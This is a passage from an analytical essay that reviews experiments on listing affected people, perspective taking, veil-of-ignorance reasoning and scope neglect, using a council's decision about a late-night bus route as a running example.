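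The first study had 614 participants, who answered the five questions in the table above. As in Baader and colleagues' experiments, acceptance didn't change overall. The researchers then divided people by whether they had seen a conflict between the project and any of the standards. Acceptance fell from 2.70 to 2.37 among those who saw a conflict, and rose from 3.81 to 3.92 among those who saw none. Hauser and colleagues call the rise a boomerang effect and suspect that some people used the questions to justify dubious decisions. They describe the finding as robust because related research has found it too.

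If the boomerang is real, its appearance with no bonus at stake favours reassurance over excuse-making as the explanation, though some participants may have wanted to please the imaginary management. But the pattern could arise even if the questions had no effect. Suppose two employees both rate a project at 3 on average, but their ratings vary by half a point from day to day. On the second occasion, one feels favourable, gives it 3.5 and sees no conflict. The other feels sceptical, gives it 2.5 and sees one. Sorting people by their answers on the second occasion will then make the two groups appear to have moved apart while the average stays the same, as in the study.

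Splitting people by moral identity avoids this problem if they fill in the scale before seeing the questions. It also means the two boomerang effects aren't really the same finding, since one occurs among people who care less about being moral and the other among people who saw nothing wrong with a project.

The second study, with 452 participants, is more relevant to listing. Hauser and colleagues added questions written by ChatGPT for each case. For the merged records, one asked whether the project might damage customers' trust in the protection of their privacy, and another whether detailed profiles might raise concerns about surveillance and data security. Participants who answered these questions, either alone or with the general ones, rated the projects about 0.2 points lower than they had without help, a statistically significant drop. The boomerang effect shrank or disappeared among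 those who answered both kinds, but appeared again among those who answered only the general questions.

Asking about a particular harm to particular people therefore seems to have more effect than asking whether an audience would approve. However, the drop is small, and the study had no group that rated the projects a second time without being asked a question, so some of the drop could come from reconsidering them. Participants could also guess which answer the researcher hopes for when a question mentions surveillance.

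Hauser and colleagues conclude that the specific questions allow more accurate judgments. But every project in the study carried an ethical risk, so greater reluctance always counted as greater accuracy, much as harshness did in Watts's experiments. Whether the company should merge the records is debatable, because the customers had agreed to the use of their data and might welcome more relevant offers.

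A company can't print case-specific questions in a code of conduct, because it doesn't know which cases will come up. Hauser and colleagues have instead built a dialogue system in which a language model reads a project description and generates the questions. That may be a sensible tool, but it takes over the task of thinking of who is affected, which a listing step leaves to the decider. The professionals in the second study didn't have to think of the customers, because the question already mentioned them.

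## Imagining another person's point of view

When a question names the customers, the employee still has to work out what they stand to gain or lose. People often do this by imagining the customers' point of view (perspective taking) instead of asking them. If they imagine it wrongly, the list will mislead them. In the bus example, a councillor who remembers the night-shift workers but puts their loss at 1 instead of 5 will still vote to cut the route.

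*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to imagine another person's point of view makes their guesses about that person more accurate. When the researchers described some of the tests to 336 online workers, 68% predicted that people who took the other's perspective would do better, and 16% predicted that they would do worse.

### Faces, lies and spouses

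In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers from photographs or short videos. Depending on the experiment, they named the emotion in 24 faces or postures, looked at a photograph of someone's eyes and picked a word for what that person was thinking, sorted 20 smiles into genuine and fake, or decided whether people in ten videos were lying. The researchers told a randomly chosen group to imagine being the person they were judging. A control group took the same test without this instruction.

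The next nine experiments gave participants more information about the person whose views they were predicting. Romantic partners predicted how much their partner liked 37 activities, such as bowling and doing the dishes, or whether their partner would want to spend a year in London or Paris. Strangers chatted briefly and then guessed each other's reactions to films, jokes or works of art. In one experiment, MBA students acted out a performance review, then guessed what the other person thought of the manager's chances of promotion.

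In the first 15 experiments, people told to imagine another person's point of view reported trying harder to do so and took longer to answer than the control group, but they were slightly less accurate. Across all 25 experiments, the effect on accuracy was d = −0.23 (95% interval −0.32 to −0.13). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person given this instruction was less accurate than about 59% of the control group.

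The evidence that imagining another person's point of view reduces accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. On the smiles test, imaginers scored significantly lower than the control group in one experiment (12.2 against 13.7 out of 20) but significantly higher in the next (14.1 against 12.4). In the nine experiments with partners and acquaintances, imaginers' guesses were further from the answers on average, but they did not get detectably fewer exactly right.

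Eyal and colleagues couldn't explain the decline. They told other groups to think especially hard, to trust their intuition or to copy the expression on the screen, and none of these instructions helped either. More broadly, they propose that imagining another person's point of view makes people consult different information they already have, which is no more reliable than what they would have used otherwise. For example, a husband who has never discussed Paris with his wife learns nothing new about her by imagining that he is her.

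The control group in these experiments also had to guess what another person thought or felt, so its members already had that person in mind. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when a councillor who would have ignored the night shift starts to think about it. Eyal and colleagues similarly suggest that politicians might use what they already know about citizens' views more often if prompted. Listing the people affected could provide that prompt, even if imagining their point of view doesn't make guesses about it more accurate.

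### Less self-centred, but no more accurate

People tend to assume that others think much as they do. Eyal and colleagues argue that reducing this self-centredness does not necessarily make people's guesses about others more accurate.

Suppose a councillor's own concern about losing the late bus is 3 out of 10, and the councillor has to guess how concerned two residents would be. Starting from 3, the councillor guesses 4 for both. After trying to imagine the residents' point of view, the councillor raises both guesses to 6.

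| Resident | True answer | Error with a guess of 4 | Error with a guess of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night-shift nurse | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Retired neighbour | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average error | | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The guesses are now 3 points from the councillor's own view instead of 1, so they are less self-centred, but the average error is the same. To reduce the error, the councillor would have to raise the guess for the nurse and leave the other unchanged, which takes some knowledge of the two people.

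Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by assuming that they matched their own. Researchers can easily miss the value of assuming similarity because they tend to study people known to disagree, such as buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats, where any move away from one's own view looks like insight.

Imagining another person's perspective didn't even reduce self-centredness consistently. In four of the experiments, participants also read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. While she is outside, her sister moves it to a red one. Readers who know where the violin is tend to overestimate the chance that Vicki will look in the red container, and those told to take her perspective did this less (d = −0.28). But when people predicted the preferences of partners and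 acquaintances, those told to imagine the other person's perspective relied on their own preferences only slightly less than the control group did, and the difference wasn't significant.

Imagining another person's point of view may be more useful with a list of affected people than in these tests, because the list is supposed to include people whose lives differ from the decider's. A councillor who drives to work probably underrates how much the late bus matters. But the councillor still has to know how far to adjust, and in the experiments with acquaintances, imagining made guesses about strangers slightly worse.

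### Asking instead

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples, together for ten years on average, and had one partner in each couple predict the other's answers to 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner's opinions on all or half of the questions.

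| What the predictor did first | Exact hits out of 20 | Hits they thought they had | Confidence (0 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 | 7.30 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 | 7.05 |
| Asked about the even-numbered questions | 7.43 | 14.45 | 7.00 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered questions | 6.35 | 13.53 | 6.65 |
| Asked about all the questions | 8.60 | 14.80 | 7.55 |

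Random guessing would score about 2.9, so these couples knew little about each other's answers even after a decade together. Asking their partner helped a lot, but imagining their partner's point of view didn't.

It is partly a foregone conclusion that asking people their opinions helped predict them. The researchers compare the people who asked to students who get the exam answers from their teacher, although these predictors heard only spoken opinions and had to turn them into numbers later. The more interesting result is that people who asked about half the questions improved only on that half. The questions were chosen to be unrelated, and real interests probably overlap more. Even so, a council that asks riders when their shifts start shouldn't assume it knows whether they could afford a taxi.

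There is little evidence for the abstract's claim that perspective taking occasionally increased confidence. In the first 15 experiments, imaginers estimated lower scores for themselves than the control group did. In the couples experiment, they expected about one more hit than the control group, which wasn't a significant difference, and their confidence ratings were slightly lower. They did overestimate their scores by more, because they expected slightly more hits and got slightly fewer.

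The stronger finding is that confidence was a nearly useless guide to accuracy. People who had just heard their partner's opinions felt about as sure as people who had imagined them. A councillor who feels certain about what the night shift needs therefore can't treat that feeling as evidence of being right.

### A smaller fair share, and more chocolate

Wrong guesses about other people can also change how someone treats them. In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) studied people dividing a limited resource. Those who considered the other members of their group said a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then took more.

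*The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, describes an experiment in which participants divided high-quality chocolate chips for a cookie-baking contest. One group stated how much they could fairly take. The other group thought about what would be fair for the others to take, then wrote down a fair amount for every party. This second task is close to listing the people a decision affects. It led people to name a smaller fair share for themselves, but they took more chips than the first group.

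A researcher who had collected only the statements about fairness would have concluded that thinking about others makes people more generous.

The likely explanation is that imagining other people's point of view makes people suspicious of them. In the 2006 book chapter *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, the same three researchers suggest that perspective taking can bring to mind cynical theories about how others will behave, especially in competition. A baker who imagines the rivals' point of view expects them to grab chips, so the baker grabs some first. This suspicion may also be unfounded. According to Eyal and colleagues, people in the 2006 negotiations who took an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be.

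Competition seems to matter. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, participants recalled either a competitor or someone they had cooperated with, and imagined negotiating with that person. Thinking about the tactics the other side would use made people more willing to use ethically questionable tactics themselves, but only against the competitor. (Asking about "tactics" rather invites suspicion, so a question about the other person's needs might have a different effect.)

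Later experiments had mixed results. In *Imagine-Self Perspective-Taking and Rational Self-Interested Behavior in a Simple Experimental Normal-Form Game*, 404 people played a two-player game. Instructions to imagine themselves in the other player's position led to more of the outcomes that rational, self-interested players would reach. In contrast, *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* found that people told to take others' perspectives made more offers that favoured the others, but weren't included in more coalitions and didn't earn more as a result.

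The people listed usually aren't competing with the decider. Councillors don't compete with night-shift workers for seats on the bus, so the chocolate result probably doesn't apply to their vote. The result is a real concern when department heads list one another's needs before dividing a budget.

### Crediting colleagues one at a time

When members of a group each say how much of the credit is theirs, their shares often add up to more than 100%, partly because people remember their own work better than other people's. In *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) tested whether people claim less credit when they list the other members and think about what each one did.

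Their first study surveyed 197 authors of journal articles written by three or more people. Some estimated only their own share of the work. The rest wrote down their coauthors' initials, considered each person's contribution, and estimated a share for everyone. On a scale where 100% means an equal share, those who listed their coauthors claimed 123% on average, and the others claimed 140%. In the fourth study, 70 people recalled a group project, and the same kind of exercise lowered claims from 154% to 125%.

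The study is good evidence that naming people one by one can change a judgment, because the researchers assigned the exercise at random. But those who did the exercise also had to give every member a percentage, which would make them notice if the total passed 100. Some of the effect may therefore come from arithmetic rather than from thinking about colleagues. The study also lacked a matched control.

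The third study shows that more modest claims aren't always more accurate. Its 136 participants wrote essays in groups of four, with two members of each group writing 15 sentences and the other two writing 5. The four shares of an essay add up to 100%, so the average claim should be 25%. Members who hadn't considered the others claimed 25.6% on average, almost exactly right. Those who had considered them claimed 21.0%, leaving about 16% of each essay unclaimed. Caruso and colleagues note that everyone could see who was writing and that participants thought poorly of the essays, so there was little overclaiming to correct. As with the retired neighbour, trying to correct a bias that wasn't there made things worse.

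The researchers were more interested in another drawback. People who had done a lot of the work, or thought they had, were less keen to work with the group again than people who had done little, but only after considering everyone's contributions. In the second study, the researchers made some of the 101 students feel they had contributed a lot by asking them for only three examples of their contributions, which is easier than thinking of ten. The table shows average interest in working together again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

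| Study | High contributors, no exercise | High contributors, after exercise | Low contributors, no exercise | Low contributors, after exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Journal authors | 4.64 | 4.67 | 4.90 | 5.53 |
| 2. Students' past projects | 5.36 | 4.08 | 5.23 | 5.38 |
| 3. Group essays | 4.21 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 4.44 |
| 4. Cooperative projects | 4.55 | 3.50 | 5.86 | 5.62 |

Considering colleagues made high contributors less keen in some studies, but it more consistently widened the gap between them and low contributors. The second and fourth studies show a drop of more than a point among high contributors, though the groups in the fourth were very small. In the first study, high contributors hardly differed, and the gap came from low contributors becoming keener. In the third, low contributors gained more than high contributors lost.

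The dissatisfaction also isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who wrote three times as much as a teammate has some reason to be annoyed, and may not have noticed the imbalance before. In the fourth study, high contributors who recalled competitive groups, where members earned individual recognition, showed no significant loss of interest.

### Caring more without knowing more

The best evidence for perspective taking concerns attitudes. Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000), in *Perspective-taking*, found that imagining another person's point of view reduced stereotyping and favouritism towards people's own group. *Building long-term empathy*, a large comparison of traditional and virtual-reality methods, cites earlier studies in which imagining another person's situation increased empathy and motivated people to help. In one of them, participants who took the perspective of a person with AIDS or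 a convicted criminal reported more positive attitudes towards that person's group as a whole. *Perspective Taking Reduces Intergroup Bias in Visual Representations of Faces* found that perspective taking reduced, but didn't eliminate, bias in how people pictured members of other groups.

Eyal and colleagues accept that perspective taking has benefits like these, but those benefits don't require an accurate picture of the other person. In one of Galinsky and Moskowitz's experiments, young participants who took an old man's perspective relied less on stereotypes when judging him. Stereotypes about age contain a good deal of truth, so those participants may have understood him less well. Researchers seldom check whether this happens. According to the scoping review *Perspective-Taking and Reactions Toward Poor Performers in Groups*, studies typically measure how intensely people take a perspective,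 not what they infer from it.

Imagining the nurse's walk home at four in the morning may lead a councillor to give her loss more weight in the weighted sum, but it doesn't measure how large the loss is. The added weight is an improvement if her loss had too little before. If the councillor imagines only the nurse, her loss may get too much weight and the shopkeeper's too little. Choosing without knowing which affected person one will be is meant to prevent such favouritism, and some experiments on it include perspective taking for comparison.

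### When to consult people

Asking people what they want or would lose is usually better than imagining it. It is also usually better than prompting a language model to speak as each stakeholder, because such prompts add no new information from the stakeholders themselves. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* reports that hearing from people can also limit the influence of imagination.

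Eyal and colleagues point out that people who are asked for their views may lie or not know their own minds. Riders who want to keep their bus have a reason to exaggerate, but the council can compare their answers with ticket sales. Young children and residents who haven't moved in yet can't answer at all, so the best substitute may be someone who has been through something similar. In another experiment that Eyal and colleagues cite, people predicted their own reaction to an event more accurately from another person's report of experiencing it than from details of the event, though they expected the opposite. By that reasoning, a council wondering how a closure would affect future residents should talk to people in a town that has already lost its night bus.

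Imagining is still useful for deciding whom to ask and what to ask them. A councillor who pictures the walk home may think of street lighting, which ticket data would not show, and can then ask night-shift workers whether it worries them. People can't tell from their own confidence which of their beliefs are guesses, so the council would do well to mark whether each entry on its list was reported by a rider or imagined by a councillor.

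## Choosing without knowing which affected person you are

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment meant to keep someone making a decision from favouring the affected person who comes most easily to mind. A councillor using it asks which decision they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. They might be the nurse, the shopkeeper, a commuter or a taxpayer who never takes the bus, so a decision that favours one of them at the others' expense would be risky.

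The philosopher John Rawls named the "veil of ignorance", and the economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar idea in 1955. *Biases in choices about fairness* illustrates the link between fairness and risk with a society in which 2% of people live in poverty. A person reassigned at random to a place in that society has a 2% chance of being poor.

### From a list to a set of weights

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a bridge and into its path. Relatively few people approve of pushing. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) asked participants to imagine they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and to say what they would selfishly want the decision-maker to do. Pushing would give them a 5 in 6 chance of living, and not pushing a 1 in 6 chance.

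This is the weighted sum from the bus example with the weights filled in. Each person gets a weight of 1/6. Pushing is worth +1 to each of the five people on the track and −1 to the person on the bridge, so the total is

5 × 1/6 − 1 × 1/6 = 4/6

which is above zero and favours pushing. A bare list would name the same six people but leave the weights open. Someone could write down all six and still decide that the person on the bridge matters most, because pushing would wrong that person in a way that the trolley doesn't wrong the others. The veil also assigns its chances by person, so five people written on one line still get 5/6 between them, which should help against scope neglect.

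Choosing behind the veil of ignorance still requires a list of the people affected. A councillor who forgets the night-shift workers doesn't consider the chance of being one of them, and so gives them no weight. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the researchers named the affected people and worked out the odds. The councillor also has to guess how bad it is to lose the bus, unless somebody asks the riders.

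### Seven experiments

The 2019 paper reports seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants in total. In each, one group did a veil exercise and then judged the ordinary version of the same dilemma, which didn't mention who they might be. In the simpler experiments, the control group judged the ordinary version straight away. The table shows the kinds of choice participants faced. The description of the hospital case comes from The Ladders, and the details of the donation come from Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020).

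| Case | Option that helps more people | Option that helps fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Footbridge | Push, and five live | Don't push, and one lives |
| Hospital short of oxygen | Nine patients get it | One patient keeps it |
| Self-driving car | Swerve, and nine pedestrians live | Drive on, and one passenger lives |
| Charity | $200 cures two people in India of blindness | $200 cures one American |

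In all four cases, people who had done the veil exercise were more likely to choose or approve the option that helps more people. The charity case is especially useful because the donation was real. Participants in these cases gave a judgment or made a choice instead of writing an essay for someone to mark, so the exercise changed their verdicts, and a fuller rationale can't explain the difference.

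A comparison with people who did no exercise can't show which part of it mattered. The veil group spent longer on the problem, thought about numbers and probabilities, and imagined being each of the people involved. Any of these might have changed their answers, even if they didn't give everyone equal weight.

### The same people with different weights

One of the later experiments, reported in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021), comes close to separating considering people from weighing them. The 735 participants read about a self-driving car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. The two groups of participants both imagined that they might be any of the ten people, but with different odds.

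| Group | Chance of being the passenger | Chance of being one of the pedestrians | Chance of being a particular pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veil | 9/90 | 81/90 | 9/90 |
| Reversed odds | 81/90 | 9/90 | 1/90 |

The reversed odds make the passenger count 81 times as much as each pedestrian. Everyone then judged the ordinary dilemma, and the veil group was more favourable to programming cars to minimise deaths. The two groups had considered the same ten people and done similar arithmetic, but they reached different verdicts on average. Anyone designing a listing step therefore has reason to consider how the entries will be weighed, as well as whether the list is complete.

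The reversed-odds group isn't a neutral control. A person with a 90% chance of being the passenger has a selfish reason to want the car to drive on, and may carry that preference into the moral judgment. The two groups would then differ even if equal odds had no effect. This is less worrying because the veil group also moved towards saving more people in the experiments where the control group did no exercise. Huang and colleagues also report that neither generic perspective taking nor anchoring on an earlier answer can explain their results.

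Other research suggests that perspective taking has a larger effect. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, review evidence that people preferred to save the larger number when they saw a self-driving car case from both the passenger's and the pedestrian's point of view, but not when they saw only the passenger's. This happened without anyone being assigned odds of being either person. Perhaps most people count lives roughly equally once they consider everyone affected, at least when the options differ only in the lives at stake. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an earlier study in which people prompted to think as the passenger were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than those prompted to think as the pedestrian. Still, most people in the passenger group preferred to save the pedestrian.

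Groups of unequal size add a further complication, because a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone affected is likely to be in the larger group. In *Effects of perspective switching and utilitarian thinking on moral judgments*, students agreed more with sacrificing one person for several when they imagined themselves among the several. The researchers suspect that people in this position present self-interest as concern for the majority. A participant with a 5 in 6 chance of being on the track might do the same. Reversing the odds doesn't rule this out, because it also makes the chooser likely to be in the minority. A case with one person on each side avoids the problem.

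### One ventilator and two patients

For their 2021 studies, Huang and colleagues asked Americans about such a case during a peak of the pandemic in the United States. A doctor has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old has arrived first, and staff are already preparing this patient for the ventilator when a 25-year-old arrives. Whichever patient gets it will live to 80. Participants were asked whether it would be acceptable for the doctor to give it to the younger patient. Half of them first imagined having a 50% chance of being each patient and said what they would selfishly want.

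In the first study, with 414 participants, 66% of the veil group found it acceptable, compared with 53% of the control group. In an exact replication, the figures were 61% and 53%. (The replication's main analysis used 1,256 participants. The 1,276 given in the abstract was the target.) The replication's 8-point effect is modest, but it varied a lot with age.

| Age, second study | No exercise | After the veil exercise |
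| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–30 | 65% | 63% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 60% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 55% |

Huang and colleagues call the effect on older participants "dramatic" and say that it reversed their opposition to favouring the young. Their headline figure for the older veil group is 62%, not the 55% in the table, because they excluded people who failed a comprehension check. This removed 37 of the 74 older people in the veil group but only 9 of the 82 in the control group. Dropping so many more people from one group partly undoes the random assignment, so the figures for all participants are more reliable. Older people's opposition clearly weakened, but the 95% interval around the 55% runs from 44% to 66%, so it's less certain that most of them ended up in favour.

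The researchers conclude that the veil removed a self-serving bias. That is plausible, since people over 60 have more in common with the patient who would lose the ventilator. But some of them may sincerely believe in first come, first served. Besides hiding the chooser's age, the exercise also spelled out that the older patient would gain 15 years and the younger one 55. The control group could have worked this out but didn't see the two figures side by side. A table of years gained might have persuaded some of the same people.

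Huang and colleagues chose the simple control on purpose, because a hospital has to decide whether to use veil reasoning, and it can decide that from the overall effect. This is a reasonable defence for a hospital, but a prompt writer can't learn from the overall effect which part of the exercise to copy.

The answers given behind the veil also differed from the moral judgments that followed. In the second study, 74% of the veil group overall said that, out of self-interest, they wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator, but only 61% then called that choice acceptable. Among those aged 18 to 30, the figures were 82% and 63%, and the 63% was no higher than in the control group. So participants weren't just repeating their first answer to appear consistent. Many seem to think that their willingness to take a gamble themselves isn't enough to justify a doctor imposing it on someone else.

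Veil reasoning might also improve how a decision looks. *COVID-19 double jeopardy* cites research suggesting that observers distrust decision-makers who justify hard choices on utilitarian grounds (by the total good the choices do), but accept such compromises more readily when they can see them from a standpoint like the veil. A hospital could therefore choose a policy first, describe it in terms of the veil afterwards, and get a better reception.

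### Is saving more people an improvement?

People who think it wrong to kill one person as a means of saving others will say that the exercise made judgments about the footbridge worse. Approval of pushing is also weak evidence of impartiality in general. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015) found that people more willing to sacrifice one person for several didn't hold more impartial views about helping strangers or making sacrifices themselves. The charity result is more convincing evidence of impartiality, because there the veil made people more likely to favour helping two foreigners over one compatriot.

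A deeper objection is that the veil gives the chooser an equal chance of being any of the six people, but doesn't give those people equal chances of surviving. If someone pushes, the chooser has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving, while the actual person on the bridge has none. Tossing a coin to decide whether to push would give each of the six a 1 in 2 chance, which some people would call fairer. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* notes that egalitarian philosophers have recommended a coin toss when a lifeboat can reach either five people or one, though the overwhelming majority of the public in its survey sent the boat to the five. A selfish chooser behind the veil will always take 5 in 6 over 1 in 2, so the exercise rules out the coin toss without any argument against it.

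Rawls would have objected to the odds too. He designed the veil for choosing a society's basic principles, and *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* says his imagined choosers don't know things such as their social status, race, gender, abilities and education. He also thought they would have no basis for assigning probabilities to the places they might occupy, so they would pick the arrangement whose worst-off members do best, a rule known as maximin. Harsanyi gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that they would pick the arrangement with the highest average. Take two invented arrangements for three people, where the numbers stand for how well each person's life goes.

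| Arrangement | The three lives | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10, 9, 2 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 4 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks A and Rawls's picks B.

Huang and colleagues tested Harsanyi's version by telling participants that the odds were equal. An early report on the project, *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017), describes the results as "contrary to the Rawlsian account", but these dilemmas are a poor test of that account. In the footbridge case, someone dies whatever happens, so the worst outcome is the same and maximin doesn't favor either choice. In the ventilator case, maximin and maximizing the average agree if they compare whole lifespans. Saving the older patient gives lifespans of 80 and 25 years, while saving the younger one gives 80 and 65, so both the average and the minimum are higher.

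In the 2021 paper, the researchers accept that experiments can't settle the moral question, and offer guidance only to those who respect the veil as a standard of impartiality. They add that the veil won't always favour the young. Vaccinating older people, for example, can bring a greater total benefit because the disease is more dangerous to them. In a later chapter, *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman go further and argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine what is right.

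That argument looks close to circular. A selfish person with an equal chance of being any of six people will prefer the option that saves five, because it gives them better odds of surviving. Participants who see this show that they can follow the odds, but critics of consequentialism dispute whether moral questions should be put in terms of such odds. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue more cautiously that a dominant preference behind the veil of ignorance can count as evidence for a moral judgment, assuming the veil is effective and robust.

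### Principles for an AI assistant

Other experiments do make people choose between the highest total and the best result for the worst-off, and their results differ. Teng, Yang and Wang found that a clear majority followed Rawls's principle behind the veil when losing basic goods carried a severe penalty, whereas earlier studies had found only a minority. When they reduced the penalty, more than a third still followed it. Some participants in the earlier studies preferred a mixture, guaranteeing everyone a minimum and getting as much as possible above it.

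Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this kind of choice with 2,508 people in five studies. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would follow the principle of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or of collecting trees for the most disadvantaged players. Control participants knew which field they had when they chose, while participants behind the veil found out only afterward.

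People behind the veil more often told the assistant to help the worst-off. In the second study, which was preregistered and had 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by about 2.6. That would raise the share of people making it from 50% to about 72%. The effect also appeared in the third study, where participants steered a figure around a simple game world in real time. The veil moved people away from the larger total when the question was who should get help, although it moved them towards the larger number when lives or eyesight were at stake.

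Weidinger and colleagues then checked whether people stood by their choices, a test close to the one Rawls favoured for a settled view. They randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some people who had gained from the principle favouring the worst-off would now do better under the other one. In the second study, 66% of the veil group in this position kept the principle favouring the worst-off, compared with 30% of the control group.

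This comparison is biased in the veil's favor. In the control group, someone with a sparse field could choose to help the worst-off simply because it benefited them, and would naturally drop the rule on moving to a dense field. Nobody behind the veil could choose for that reason, so those who picked the rule were more likely to believe in it, or to dislike risk, from the start. The gap could therefore appear even if the veil changed nobody's convictions. Also, only 29% of those in the veil group who had chosen the largest harvest kept that choice when it stopped benefiting them.

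The paper attributes the effect on choices to thoughts of fairness. Participants wrote down why they had chosen their principle, and raters who didn't know which group each participant was in noted any mention of fairness or equality. In the first study, such mentions accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. But participants gave their reasons after choosing and seeing how the harvest turned out, and fairness is an obvious reason to give for having picked a rule that helps "the most disadvantaged". In the fourth study, participants knew that the other three players were bots, and the veil still made them more likely to choose the rule that helps the worst-off. Since people have little reason to be fair to bots, at least some participants may have been protecting themselves against being given a bad field.

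The fifth study, with 235 participants, replaced the wording of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed participants only charts of who would get what. The veil no longer had a detectable effect on which principle they chose, though with a sample this small, the study could have missed a moderate effect. People behind the veil were still more likely to mention fairness when explaining their choice, with odds about 2.4 times those of the control group.

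## How lists change the weight given to large numbers of people

An ordinary list of affected parties usually has one line for each group, whereas the veil of ignorance counts people one by one. The effect of listing on the weight given to large groups therefore depends on how well people adjust for the size of each group, and on how the writer of the list has grouped people.

### Birds in oil ponds

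The best-known evidence of scope neglect comes from Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia how much their households would pay to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in waste-oil ponds by covering the ponds with wire nets. They told each shopper, at random, that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

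With about 285 usable answers per group, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. A rough 95% interval for the difference in average offers between the largest and smallest versions, calculated from the published means and spreads, runs from −$21 to $37. People may therefore have offered up to about 50% more to save 100 times as many birds, but not much more.

Exxon paid for the research after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, when it expected a survey of this type to be used against it in a damages claim. It stood to benefit if the method looked unreliable, although one of the researchers later wrote that Exxon put no pressure on them. The researchers also excluded about 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or objected to the question.

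Carson (1997) defends the method in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* and raises more specific objections. The three versions also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a shopper who went by the percentages would have seen three small problems. A few very large offers distorted the averages. When Carson used a version of the data without the top and bottom tenths, offers rose with the share of birds saved, by about $17 from a base of $47. Carson concedes that anyone who trusts quick shopping-mall surveys should probably count this one as evidence of insensitivity.

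Schkade and Payne asked 87 people the same questions and had them think aloud as they answered. The offers look more sensible in Carson's reanalysis of their data.

| Birds saved | Mall survey, average | Thinking aloud, average | Thinking aloud, median | Thinking aloud, average without the six largest offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $80 | $84 | $25 | $38 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $62 | $30 | $45 |
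| 200,000 | $88 | $122 | $50 | $61 |

Deciding which answers to drop after seeing the data makes it easier to find the expected pattern, but the medians rise even with every answer included. Carson also counts more than 30 other tests that compared separate groups, and blames unclear questions for much of the apparent insensitivity. In one survey, people offered about $29 to protect a single wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57, although the single area had a tenth of the land.

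People therefore do seem to respond to numbers, but far less than proportionally. This is partly reasonable for payments, because a household that would give $80 to save 2,000 birds probably can't give $8,000 to save 200,000. That reason doesn't apply to a council weighing other people's losses, because its budget doesn't limit how much those losses matter.

### One child, two children and a statistic

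Donation experiments suggested that a larger number of victims can even reduce the help people give. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a university campus $5 each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about a young girl and saw her picture. Others read facts about hunger in Africa, including that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children. Those who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the facts gave $1.17.

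This gap is known as the identified-victim effect. The girl differed from the millions both in being one person and in being easy to picture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of numbers. Kogut and Ritov separated these factors by asking for the same sum to treat either one sick child or a group of eight, with names and pictures in some versions. People gave far more to the single identified child than to the identified group.

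In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues tested whether donations fall when a second child is added. Swedish students read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl, or Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or both. When the donations were hypothetical, students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the two together. With real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5, a difference significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. In another experiment, each participant saw children alone, in pairs and in groups of eight, and average donations fell from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two.

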